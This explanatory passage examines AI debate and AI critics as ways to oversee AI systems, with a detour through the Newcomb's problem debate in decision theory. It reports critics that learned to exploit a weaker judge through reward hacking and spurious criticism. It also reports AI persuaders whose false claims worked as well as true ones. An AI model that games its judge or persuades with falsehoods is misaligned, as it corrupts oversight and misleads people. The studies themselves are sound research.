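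Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of only summarising them. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% with one. The researchers tested only five pairings and present this explanation as a hypothesis. It is plausible, because a critic can't help a judge much if it is no more accurate than the judge or if the judge doesn't check its claims.

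Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In 94–99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. Unlike a devil's advocate, this critic was free to agree, so its disagreement was itself a sign that something might be wrong.

### Training with debate

In these experiments, the debaters' abilities stayed fixed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Such training often leads to reward hacking, in which a system learns to score highly by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

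In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge assessed it. As training went on, the judge approved more solutions while fewer were correct. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic that gained whatever the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held up after peaking.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the fact that accuracy did not collapse. Without the correct answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

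Debate alone did not prevent exploitation of the judge. In early trials with no limit on the length of its criticism, the critic soon won almost every debate, and the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. They expect debate training to normally lead to exploitation of the judge unless the players are restricted in some way. They also report that in a similar study by Wells and others, accuracy increased while the critic learned to win with spurious criticism.

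Extra rounds mattered more here than they did for Elasky and colleagues. Letting the solver reply to the critic did not help with the ordinary judge, but with a deliberately weakened judge it improved both the verdicts and the solver's accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics with access to the correct answers. The critics learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but they improved only slowly when their task was to convince the judge of the right verdict. The French ten-year-olds who had solved the stamp problem had similar difficulty convincing their groups.

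### Persuasion without an opponent

An AI system can be very persuasive without being more persuasive when it is right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had been paid to research them.

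The elite debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment on giving to charity, a conversation with an AI system raised the average donation out of a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

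The AI systems' persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. An AI system limited to human speed and message length made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Accuracy mattered much less, since false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

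These conversations resembled consultancy, because nobody was there to challenge a false claim. They show that listeners are poor at spotting such claims by themselves, but not that a false claim would survive an equally able opponent. A simple model separates the two questions:

**odds that the true side wins = (skill of the true side / skill of the false side) × truth advantage**

Skill here means the ability to persuade regardless of the facts, which is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The truth advantage is how much easier it is to win when one is right. With a truth advantage of 2, the true side wins two-thirds of the time against an equally skilled opponent, but only 40% of the time against one three times as skilled. Multiplying both sides' skill by the same factor doesn't change these win rates.

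A debate between two copies of one model makes the debaters' skills roughly equal, so any improvement in the judges' accuracy reflects the truth advantage. For the 324 human judges, the odds of being right rose from 0.94 to 1.42, which suggests a truth advantage of about 1.5 for those questions. The advantage may depend on skill. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Khan and colleagues found that selecting debaters for persuasiveness improved the judges' accuracy. However, those debates were about a text hidden from the judges, so more skilful debaters may simply have found better evidence in it.

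### From known answers to disputed ones

Researchers can score accuracy only if they know the right answer, so the team that tested the 507 people avoided politically divisive subjects, even though people hold stronger prior beliefs about them. Hackenburg and colleagues used disputed policies but measured only how far opinions moved. Applying the results to a question like the Repugnant Conclusion is therefore an extrapolation.

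It is doubtful that these results extend to philosophy, given the conditions under which debate helped. The paper on the human experiment suggests that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when they have to revise a belief they already hold. Philosophers in an old dispute mostly know the main arguments already. The first condition that Elasky and colleagues identified is that the critic is better than the judge at recognising what is true, and no one can measure this for premises about the value of lives. Their second condition, that the judge checks the critic's claims, is easier to meet for an inference than for a premise, so the results apply better to disputes about validity.

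The extrapolation would be better supported if the truth advantage persisted as answers became harder to demonstrate. Researchers could test this on arithmetic, then on forecasts that later events will settle, then on historical disputes that unopened archives will settle. If the advantage stayed near 1.5 or grew, it would be reasonable to expect some advantage on similar questions that nobody can settle. If it fell towards 1, there would be little reason to expect any in philosophy.

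Debaters could also use only the physics of 1932 to argue about von Neumann's proof before judges who had never heard of it. If the judges usually accepted Hermann's objection, that would be evidence that debate can expose a deep flaw in an admired argument. But today's models were probably trained on Bell's work, so they would have to argue without relying on it.

Agreement among the judges would not be enough to support the extrapolation, because both consultancy and group discussion made people more confident without making them more accurate. On a question with no known answer, an observer could see how confident people were but could not check whether they were right.

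## Newcomb's problem as a debate without an agreed end

Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years, although they agree on almost every fact in it. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. It concerns a being who has often predicted people's choices and, as far as anyone knows, has never been wrong.

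A player sees an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Yesterday a being put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Nozick, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, reported that almost everyone found the right choice obvious, but that they split almost evenly over which choice it was.

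### Two calculations

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. The expected values are:

**One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000**

**Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000**

This calculation treats the player's choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box, as evidential decision theory requires. It favours one-boxing if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

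But the opaque box is already full or empty, and nothing the player does now can change that. In either column of the table, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning it turns out better in every possible state of the world. Causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice can bring about, recommends two-boxing.

Both sides agree that dominance reasoning can mislead. A student might reason that, whether they pass or fail, they will be better off not having studied. This is a bad argument because studying makes passing more likely. Causal theorists conclude that dominance is reliable if the choice has no effect on the state of the world. Evidential theorists also require that the choice provide no evidence about that state, and in Newcomb's problem it provides very strong evidence.

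Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a book with the same title, suggests that realistic versions of the problem may arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas. For example, if two people who think alike must each decide whether to cooperate, each one's choice is evidence of what the other will do.

### Alice, Bob and a judge

Suppose Alice argues for taking one box and Bob for taking both, before a judge who accepts both calculations but does not know which to act on.

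Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* presents the question of why two-boxers aren't rich as the original case for one-boxing. People who take one box tend to leave rich, and people who take both tend to leave poor. If 1,000 people make each choice, the one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000.

Bob replies that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, and that a fair comparison is between people who found the same amount in the box. Ten of the two-boxers found it full and left with $1,001,000, while the 990 one-boxers who found it full left with $1,000,000. Among those who found it empty, the two-boxers were again $1,000 better off. The judge can confirm both comparisons but still has to decide which one measures how rational a choice is.

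Bob then turns to the smoking lesion. In this case, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Suppose smoking is worth 10 units of pleasure, cancer is worth −1,000, and 80% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers get cancer. Smoking then has an evidential expected value of 10 − 800 = −790, against −200 for not smoking. Alice's rule seems to require people to give up a harmless pleasure, although giving it up cannot protect them from cancer. *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008) describes a similar case, in which someone who wants to watch television refrains because watching is a sign, but not a cause, of idiocy.

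Alice can answer with the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, she can notice the desire before she chooses. Suppose 80% of people with that desire get cancer whether or not they smoke. For someone who has noticed it, smoking is worth −790 and not smoking −800, so her rule recommends smoking. Bob could change the case so that the lesion acts without any noticeable desire. Alice would then have to accept the unwelcome advice or revise her theory. *Egan and Agents* revises the theory by giving a test for when such probabilities mislead and proposing to treat them as equal when they do.

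Alice can also attack causal decision theory. Egan (2005) writes in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* that he adopted the causal theory because the evidential rule gives bad advice in some cases. He then found cases that seemed just as bad for the causal theory. Joyce (2012) discusses one in which a woman is aiming a gun at a despot whose death would improve her country. Most people who can bring themselves to shoot have a lesion that also makes them miss. Shooting is worth 10 without the lesion and −30 with it, and not shooting is worth 0.

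Suppose 90% of people who shoot have the lesion, 10% of the others do, and the woman thinks she has a 20% chance of having it. By the causal rule, shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so she should shoot. But deciding to shoot would be strong evidence that she has the lesion. If she used the 90% figure, shooting would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 30 = −26.

Joyce replies that Egan makes her choose before she has used all her information. As she leans towards shooting, she should become more confident that she has the lesion. When her confidence reaches 25%, shooting and not shooting are both worth 0, so the theory permits either. This reply answers the charge that the theory ignores her evidence, but it will not satisfy anyone who is sure that she ought not to shoot.

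The table marks what a judge could check in each part of the debate.

| Argument | What the judge can check | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $990,000 against $11,000 | Whether to treat one's own choice as evidence |
| Dominance | $1,000 more in each column | Whether dominance applies when the choice is evidence |
| "Why aren't you rich?" | Both comparisons of winnings | Which comparison measures rationality |
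| Smoking lesion | The values before and after noticing the desire | Whether a rational person can always notice it |
| The woman with the gun | The values at 20%, 25% and 90% | Which probability should guide her choice |

Every argument contains a calculation that the judge can check, and then depends on a principle about rational choice. Later papers follow the same pattern. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem does not already refute causal decision theory, Egan's cases do not either, so the judge must again decide whether Newcomb's problem refutes it. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020) revises the causal theory by separating two kinds of good news that a choice can bring: that the world is already good, and that the choice itself will improve it. If only the second kind counts, the woman has a reason not to shoot, but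 the player still has no reason to leave the $1,000. Fusco (2023) defends causal decision theory against a formal proof by the philosopher Adam Elga.

### Weighing the principles

Nozick returned to the problem in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). In 1993 he proposed giving some weight to both evidential and causal expected value. One-boxing's evidential expected value is $979,000 higher than two-boxing's, and its causal expected value is $1,000 lower, so anyone who gives the evidential value more than about 0.1% of the weight should take one box. If the transparent box held $900,000 instead, the evidential value would need about 92% of the weight to favor one-boxing. The judge can check these thresholds, but the problem doesn't determine the right weights.

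Other writers reject both theories. The Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* describes logical decision theory, under which people should act as if they were choosing the output of their own decision procedure. A predictor who has worked out that procedure will have predicted its output, so this principle favours one-boxing. The judge therefore has three principles to compare.

### How philosophers divide

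PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* reports the views of 931 philosophers in 2009, and its *Survey Results* reports the views of a larger group in 2020. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* singles out the 2020 respondents who worked at departments comparable to those of 2009, and those who specialized in decision theory.

| Group | Two boxes | One box | Two-boxers' share of those choosing a side |
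|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, all 931 | 31.4% | 21.3% | 60% |
| 2020, all 1,071 who answered | 39.0% | 31.2% | 56% |
| 2020, 470 at comparable departments | 43% | 28% | 61% |
| 2020, 48 decision theorists | 73% | 21% | 78% |

The remaining answers were 47.4% of the total in 2009 and 30.8% in 2020. Much of the drop arose because the 2009 figures included people who skipped the question or did not know the problem well, while the 2020 figures left out 714 such people. PhilPapers warns against comparing the two years' results directly, since the populations differ. At comparable departments, the balance between the two sides hardly changed between 2009 and 2020.

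Decision theorists favour two boxes much more strongly than other philosophers do. They may understand the arguments better, but they may also have learned causal decision theory from the same teachers and textbooks. The survey included only 48 of them, so the exact share who favour two boxes is uncertain.

### Questions with and without right answers

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes DTBench, a test for language models that separates the checkable part of the subject from the disputed part. Its 407 multiple-choice questions have right answers and concern decisions in which a model faces reliable predictions of its own behaviour or meets near-copies of itself. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Cooper independently validated them all. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly.

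A further 130 questions measure models' attitudes to decision theory, and Cooper and colleagues leave these out of their index of reasoning ability. A reasoning question might ask what the evidential rule recommends when a predictor is right 99% of the time, while an attitude question might ask how many boxes to take. A model can answer nearly every reasoning question correctly without giving anyone a reason to trust its answer about how many boxes to take.

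### Converting ideal agnostics

By van Inwagen's standard, a successful argument would convince an impartial audience in an ideal debate. The audience is made up of "ideal agnostics", a phrase Alexander quotes in *Three Consequences of van Inwagen's Account of Philosophical Success*. An ideal opponent answers the argument, and everyone has unlimited time and the highest degree of intelligence and objectivity. Van Inwagen thinks that no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion has succeeded, because a successful one would probably have produced wider agreement among actual philosophers. By that reasoning, neither Alice nor Bob has a successful argument.

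Alexander objects that anyone who starts out undecided would then have to stay undecided forever. He also finds it hard to see how an ideal proponent and an ideal opponent could both base their views on arguments that do not persuade an ideal audience.

Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, criticises van Inwagen's standard for not specifying how strong the evidence must be. A judge whose confidence in two-boxing rises from 50% to 60% has become a convert if the test is "more likely than not", but not if it is "beyond reasonable doubt". Hanna adds that ideal agnostics may have different intuitions, so the same argument might convert some and not others. He also points out that van Inwagen's pessimism seems to defeat itself, because if it is a substantive philosophical claim, it implies that no argument for it succeeds.

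Hanna proposes instead that an argument succeeds if enough of the ideal audience would find that it meets the appropriate standard of evidence. This is more realistic, but he leaves open how many are enough, and no calculation about the boxes can settle that. If the 48 decision theorists were the audience, the argument for two-boxing would pass at a threshold of 70% and fail at 80%.

### When to stop

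In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and decision theory, described philosophy as interminable debate, in which people can always answer one argument with another. The debate about primes ends with one number that the judge can test, but a debate about Newcomb's problem has no such last step. A judge who stopped after Alice's question about riches might choose one box, and a judge who also heard Bob's reply might choose two, so the verdict would depend partly on the length limit.

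For AI debate to work as a check, a disputed claim must break down into parts that the judge can verify in a reasonable time. Newcomb's problem meets this condition only in part. The condition may be too strict, since a judge who cannot verify a claim can still find it more plausible than the opposing claim. If the judge only has to decide which claim is more plausible, Alice and Bob can finish their debate. But the judge will then tend to choose the debater whose principle the judge already finds plausible, which is Bob for the causal principle and Alice for the evidential one.

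Defenders of debate can reply that it is useful even if it never settles the conclusion. Judges can compare arguments without knowing how many boxes to take, and Cooper and colleagues use expert ratings of arguments for this reason. Debate can also remove mistakes. Bob has to give up any claim that two-boxers end up richer on average, and Alice has to admit that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the box holds. If Ahmed is right, the judge also learns not to count Egan's cases as a separate objection to causal decision theory.

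These gains only partly support the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose 60% of flawed arguments contain a mistake that a judge can check, while the only flaw in the rest is a false principle of choice. If debate exposes every checkable mistake but no false principles, and sound arguments always survive, the likelihood ratio of survival is 1 / 0.4, or 2.5. Survival then raises the probability that an argument is sound from 0.2 to about 0.38.

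That estimate suits arguments that contain honest mistakes. A debater who benefits from winning has a reason to get all the arithmetic right and rely on a false principle that the judge cannot test. If every flawed argument took that form, all of them would survive and the ratio would fall to 1. The assumption also requires one of the two answers to be false. If people can rationally follow either principle, neither Alice nor Bob has told a lie that the other could refute.

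## Language models as critics of arguments

Mathematics is the easiest place to see whether a language model can help refute a claim that has survived for decades, because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by calculating. A judge has no such test for a principle of rational choice. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939.

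### A counterexample in three variables

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant at a point measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volumes there. If the determinant is not zero, the map sends different points in the immediate neighbourhood to different places.

The Jacobian conjecture says that if the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses it. No two points, however far apart, could then have the same image. This is easy to prove with one variable, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line, such as 2*x* + 1.

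Alpöge's map turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three numbers:

1. (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
2. *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
3. 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different points have the same image. At the first, (0, 0, −1/4), *x* and *y* are both 0, so only the *z* in the first formula remains and the image is (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second, (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. The formulas then give:

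1. −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
2. −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
3. 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The second point also maps to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. The third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), differs from the second only in the signs of *x* and *y*, and has the same image.

Checking the determinant takes longer by hand but is routine for a computer. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), said the result had already passed a check in Lean, a proof-checking language, by the time he woke up the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it independently with another program, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Several independent mathematicians also verified it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

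At first nobody could explain why the map worked. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives an explanation that builds on other mathematicians' work. After a change of variables, the map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial is the product of three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, which is why three points share an image. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, describes another way to find such a map.

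*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) constructs counterexamples for every number of variables above two. The conjecture is still open for two variables, as *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) notes.

The general conjecture had therefore survived for 87 years despite being false, partly because the counterexample was so hard to find. By the formula Tao uses, the determinant of such a map could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which have to vanish. The map's three polynomials have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed, so the long failure to find a counterexample was only weak evidence for the conjecture.

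### Fourteen models shown the answer

Recognising a counterexample should be much easier than finding one. The blogger minimaxir (2026) gave 14 models from different developers the map, its determinant and the three points, in a message from a user who thought they had found a counterexample. The models could not search the web. Seven confirmed the counterexample, five rejected it, one ran out of space before answering, and one responded with a request for more information.

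All five models that rejected the map falsely claimed that its determinant was not constant. In a second version of the message, the user said that a cat had typed the formula by jumping on the keyboard. Judging from the replies minimaxir quotes, at least one of the five, GLM 5.2, now found that the determinant was −2 everywhere. A model may therefore give different answers to the same question.

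This informal test used only one true claim, so it shows that some models reject a correct refutation, but not how often they accept a false one. To measure that, minimaxir would also have had to show them maps with a small error, such as a changed coefficient. The five mistakes did no harm here because mathematicians could rely on the calculation. They would matter more to someone who had only the models' verdicts.

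### Attacking and repairing definitions

Philosophers also use counterexamples, but no program can check whether a situation counts as a game or a lie. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested models on this kind of problem, using 20 concepts such as *friend*, *weed*, *to lie* and *to forgive*. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each. One copy of a model then proposed a counterexample, another copy repaired the definition, and the process repeated.

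A counterexample was valid if the definition wrongly included or excluded the case. For example, under one definition, a game is an activity done for fun. A model's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who does not enjoy playing, and everyone who rated it accepted it. Another definition required neighbours to live close to each other, and a model's counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. The raters rejected this because two miles can be close in the countryside.

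Two researchers and three philosophy graduate students each rated 60 counterexamples produced by Claude Opus 4.5. On average they judged 32% of them valid, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. In one disputed case, Opus cited developmental psychologists and game theorists in accepting children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a counterexample to the definition of a game. Four of the five people said that it was not a game.

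The paper's figures make it possible to reconstruct how all 300 human verdicts compared with the model's:

| | Opus accepted | Opus rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepted | 84 | 12 | 96 |
| Person rejected | 96 | 108 | 204 |

If the human verdicts are right, Opus accepted 88% of valid counterexamples and 47% of invalid ones. Its acceptance has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, which raises the probability that a counterexample is valid from 32% to 47%. Its rejection lowers that probability to 10%. By these figures, Opus is much better at ruling out invalid counterexamples than at confirming valid ones.

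The human verdicts are an imperfect standard, however. Any two of the five people agreed on only 57–78% of the items, and Opus agreed with individuals about as often. But random differences of opinion would not explain why Opus was so much more lenient. In 96 of the 108 disagreements, it accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

### Fifty rounds of repair

Drucker and Mahowald also ran the game for 50 rounds with three models from different companies taking turns at random: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones. Opus 4.5 rated the results.

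| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Counterexamples rated valid | 48% | 9% |

The definitions' rated accuracy rose modestly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. Opus was more lenient than people, so the true share of valid counterexamples was probably lower throughout.

By the last round, more than nine in ten attacks failed, but the definitions were no more accurate than after two rounds. Someone who knew only that a definition had survived dozens of attacks might have thought it much improved. The models had been told not to merely list exceptions, but their repairs often did. Like monster-barring, listing exceptions protects a definition without explaining anything. The attacks may have failed simply because a 95-word definition full of special cases is harder to attack.

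Some repairs also undid earlier ones. When Opus played against itself, the requirement that an expert understand the principles of a subject appeared and disappeared about four times in each series. Showing the models all the previous counterexamples and repairs did not produce better counterexamples.

Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the same game, so human philosophers might do no better in 50 quick rounds. Clark, Goldman and Nozick published their repairs to the definition of knowledge over eighteen years, and each proposed a general condition, which the models seldom did.

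### Rating objections instead of conclusions

An objection can be good or bad even if nobody knows whether the conclusion it attacks is true. The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset uses this to test models on philosophical questions, decision theory and AI risk. It contains 560 position texts and 1,461 objections to them. A model rates the objections, and researchers compare its ratings with those of human experts.

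Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, describe an earlier, smaller version and the rubric. Experts give each objection seven scores from 0 to 1:

- **Centrality** is how much it would damage the position if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength** is how far the objection refutes those claims.
- **Correctness** is the share of its statements that are true.
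- **Clarity** is how precisely a reader can work out what it means.
- **Dead weight** is the share of it that contributes nothing.
- **Single issue** is how far it keeps to one point.
- **Overall** is a general judgment of its quality.

Centrality multiplied by strength measures how far the objection refutes the whole position. A product of 0.25 means someone who had found the position convincing should reduce their confidence in it by a quarter. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have a 50% chance of being true, independently, and that either would make Z true. Z then has a 75% chance. Proving X false would lower that to 50%, a reduction of one-third, so an objection to X alone has a centrality of about 1/3.

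### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

Premise 1 is only a claim about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so the first objection, that it already contains a moral claim (an "ought"), is mistaken. Someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations could accept premise 1 without contradiction.

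A better objection is that the moral claim is in premise 2. If all her beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. Someone who denies all moral obligations can accept premise 1 only by rejecting premise 2.

Three experts gave the first objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the better one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the first objection 0.9. It correctly identified premise 1 as a description of a belief, but then claimed that the belief's content smuggled in a moral claim. The objection identifies the right kind of fault but in the wrong place, so it is not a solution by Aristotle's standard. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

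### How far to trust the experts

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections, and most have no second rating, so the scores depend heavily on one person's judgment. To see how much this mattered, the researchers had four to six people independently rate about 50 objections and then discuss them for seven or eight hours. The raters resolved most of their large disagreements, many of which came from reading a text differently. They also largely agreed about the strength of one objection even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true.

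Three large disagreements remained, one of them over an intuition. A position text claimed that only other people's actions can make someone unfree. The objection compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argued that neither is free to walk. Four raters gave the objection overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. Rating arguments avoids some of the difficulty of judging conclusions, but it returns when an argument rests on an intuition that the raters do not share.

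Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest models. This is a good way to catch her own mistakes, but it would miss any that the models also made.

Writing style is another problem, because a model could score well just by recognising who wrote an objection. Objections written by models are disproportionately weak, and the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. The raters did not see who wrote each objection, but they could often tell when a model had.

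### Current scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The dataset's creators estimate that even the best possible ratings would score only about 85, because expert ratings are noisy.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and DTBench, the decision theory test, makes up 20%. The other 20% is ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model should not give "A and B" a higher probability than A, which is the mistake many people made about Linda. If perfect answers score 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two, the ceiling of the index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100, or 91.

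As of 10 August 2026, the highest LMCA score reported by Cooper and colleagues is Claude Opus 5's 73.6 ± 2.1. The best models' scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimate that scores will start to reach the ceiling in about a year.

A high LMCA score would not show that a model is strict enough. Suppose the experts rate three objections 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and a model rates them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The correlation is perfect, although the model rates every objection 0.4 higher than the experts do. Opus 4.5 made this kind of error in the Counterexample Game. The index also does not yet measure how well models come up with their own objections, though the researchers hope to add this.

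### Training a better judge

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how researchers used the expert ratings to train Qwen 3.6-27B, a relatively small model, to predict an expert's rating of an objection as a single digit. They measured how often it put two objections to the same position in the wrong order, counting a mistake more heavily if the experts had rated the two very differently. On objections it had not seen in training, the model closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8.

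Most of the improvement came from learning to reject poor objections. The table shows how often the judge gave at least 0.9 to objections that the experts rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the weak objections | Number | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the judge may have mistaken fluent or confident writing for good reasoning. Another possible cause is that the dataset's creators picked some model-written objections partly because other models had disagreed about them or rated them highly, which made these objections more likely than average to fool a judge.

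The trained model might also have learned only to give low scores to text that sounded like a model's. To test this, the researchers had the objections reworded, and the improvement persisted. The results were less consistent for Mandarin translations, where the trained model did worse than the original in two of five trials. Longer training in one of the trials improved its results in both languages.

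These results are encouraging, but the judge is trained to predict the ratings of a few experts, mostly Cooper, so successful training would reproduce their mistakes. The researchers also expect that a model rewarded for high ratings from such a judge would learn to exploit its weaknesses, as the critics did when Kenton and colleagues trained them against a weaker judge.

### What a model's verdict is worth

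Suppose a model criticises an argument and then decides whether its criticism succeeds. If it claims to defeat 50% of sound arguments and 60% of flawed ones, 50% of the sound arguments and 40% of the flawed ones survive. The likelihood ratio of survival is 0.5 / 0.4, or 1.25. If an argument initially had a 0.2 probability of being sound, survival would raise that probability to only about 0.24, and defeat would lower it to only about 0.17.

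These rates are hypothetical, but they show why a critic that finds fault with nearly everything is of little use. The table shows how the result changes if the model reports fewer nonexistent flaws, catches more real ones, or both.

| Sound arguments defeated | Flawed arguments defeated | Likelihood ratio of survival | Probability that a survivor is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1.25 | 0.24 |
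| 10% | 60% | 2.25 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 95% | 10 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 95% | 18 | 0.82 |

Reducing false accusations helps, but catching more flaws matters more for survival. However, the model in the third row still rejects half of all sound arguments, so anyone who accepted its verdicts would discard them too.

Someone who can check each objection does not need to rely on the model's verdict. They can keep any objections that work and throw out the rest, which only waste time. This happened with the Jacobian conjecture. Checking also works for invalid inferences in philosophy, but seldom for disputed premises about the value of lives or the rationality of one-boxing.

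### Many critics with the same faults

Using more critics could compensate for weak ones. Suppose 100 independent models each have the rates in the first row of the table. On average, 50 of them will claim to defeat a sound argument and 60 a flawed one. If exactly 50 do, the likelihood ratio is

**(0.5 / 0.6)⁵⁰ × (0.5 / 0.4)⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7**

and the probability that the argument is sound rises from 0.2 to about 0.66. But if the models always reach the same verdict, 100 of them are worth no more than one, and survival raises the probability to only 0.24.

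Real models are probably somewhere in between. The five that rejected the Jacobian counterexample came from five different developers, and all made the same false claim. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a common blind spot than it seems, because the shared image is so easy to check that a model looking for a fault had little to dispute except the determinant.

Drucker and Mahowald found that separate series of attacks by Opus tended to succeed against the same concepts. On average, 55% of its counterexamples to definitions of *neighbour* were valid, but only 12% of those to definitions of *mistake*. Drucker and Mahowald attribute such differences to the concepts themselves. But a blind spot shared by every copy of Opus would produce the same pattern, so running more copies could not show which explanation is right.

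Mixing models could in principle improve criticism, but it doesn't guarantee it. In the Counterexample Game, mixed groups produced valid counterexamples 21% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus alone. Drucker and Mahowald think this is probably because Opus was the more capable model. The mixed series were also five times as long, and valid counterexamples became rarer in later rounds. Neither this experiment nor the one with mixed panels of judges isolates the effect of variety.

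### Critics who want to please

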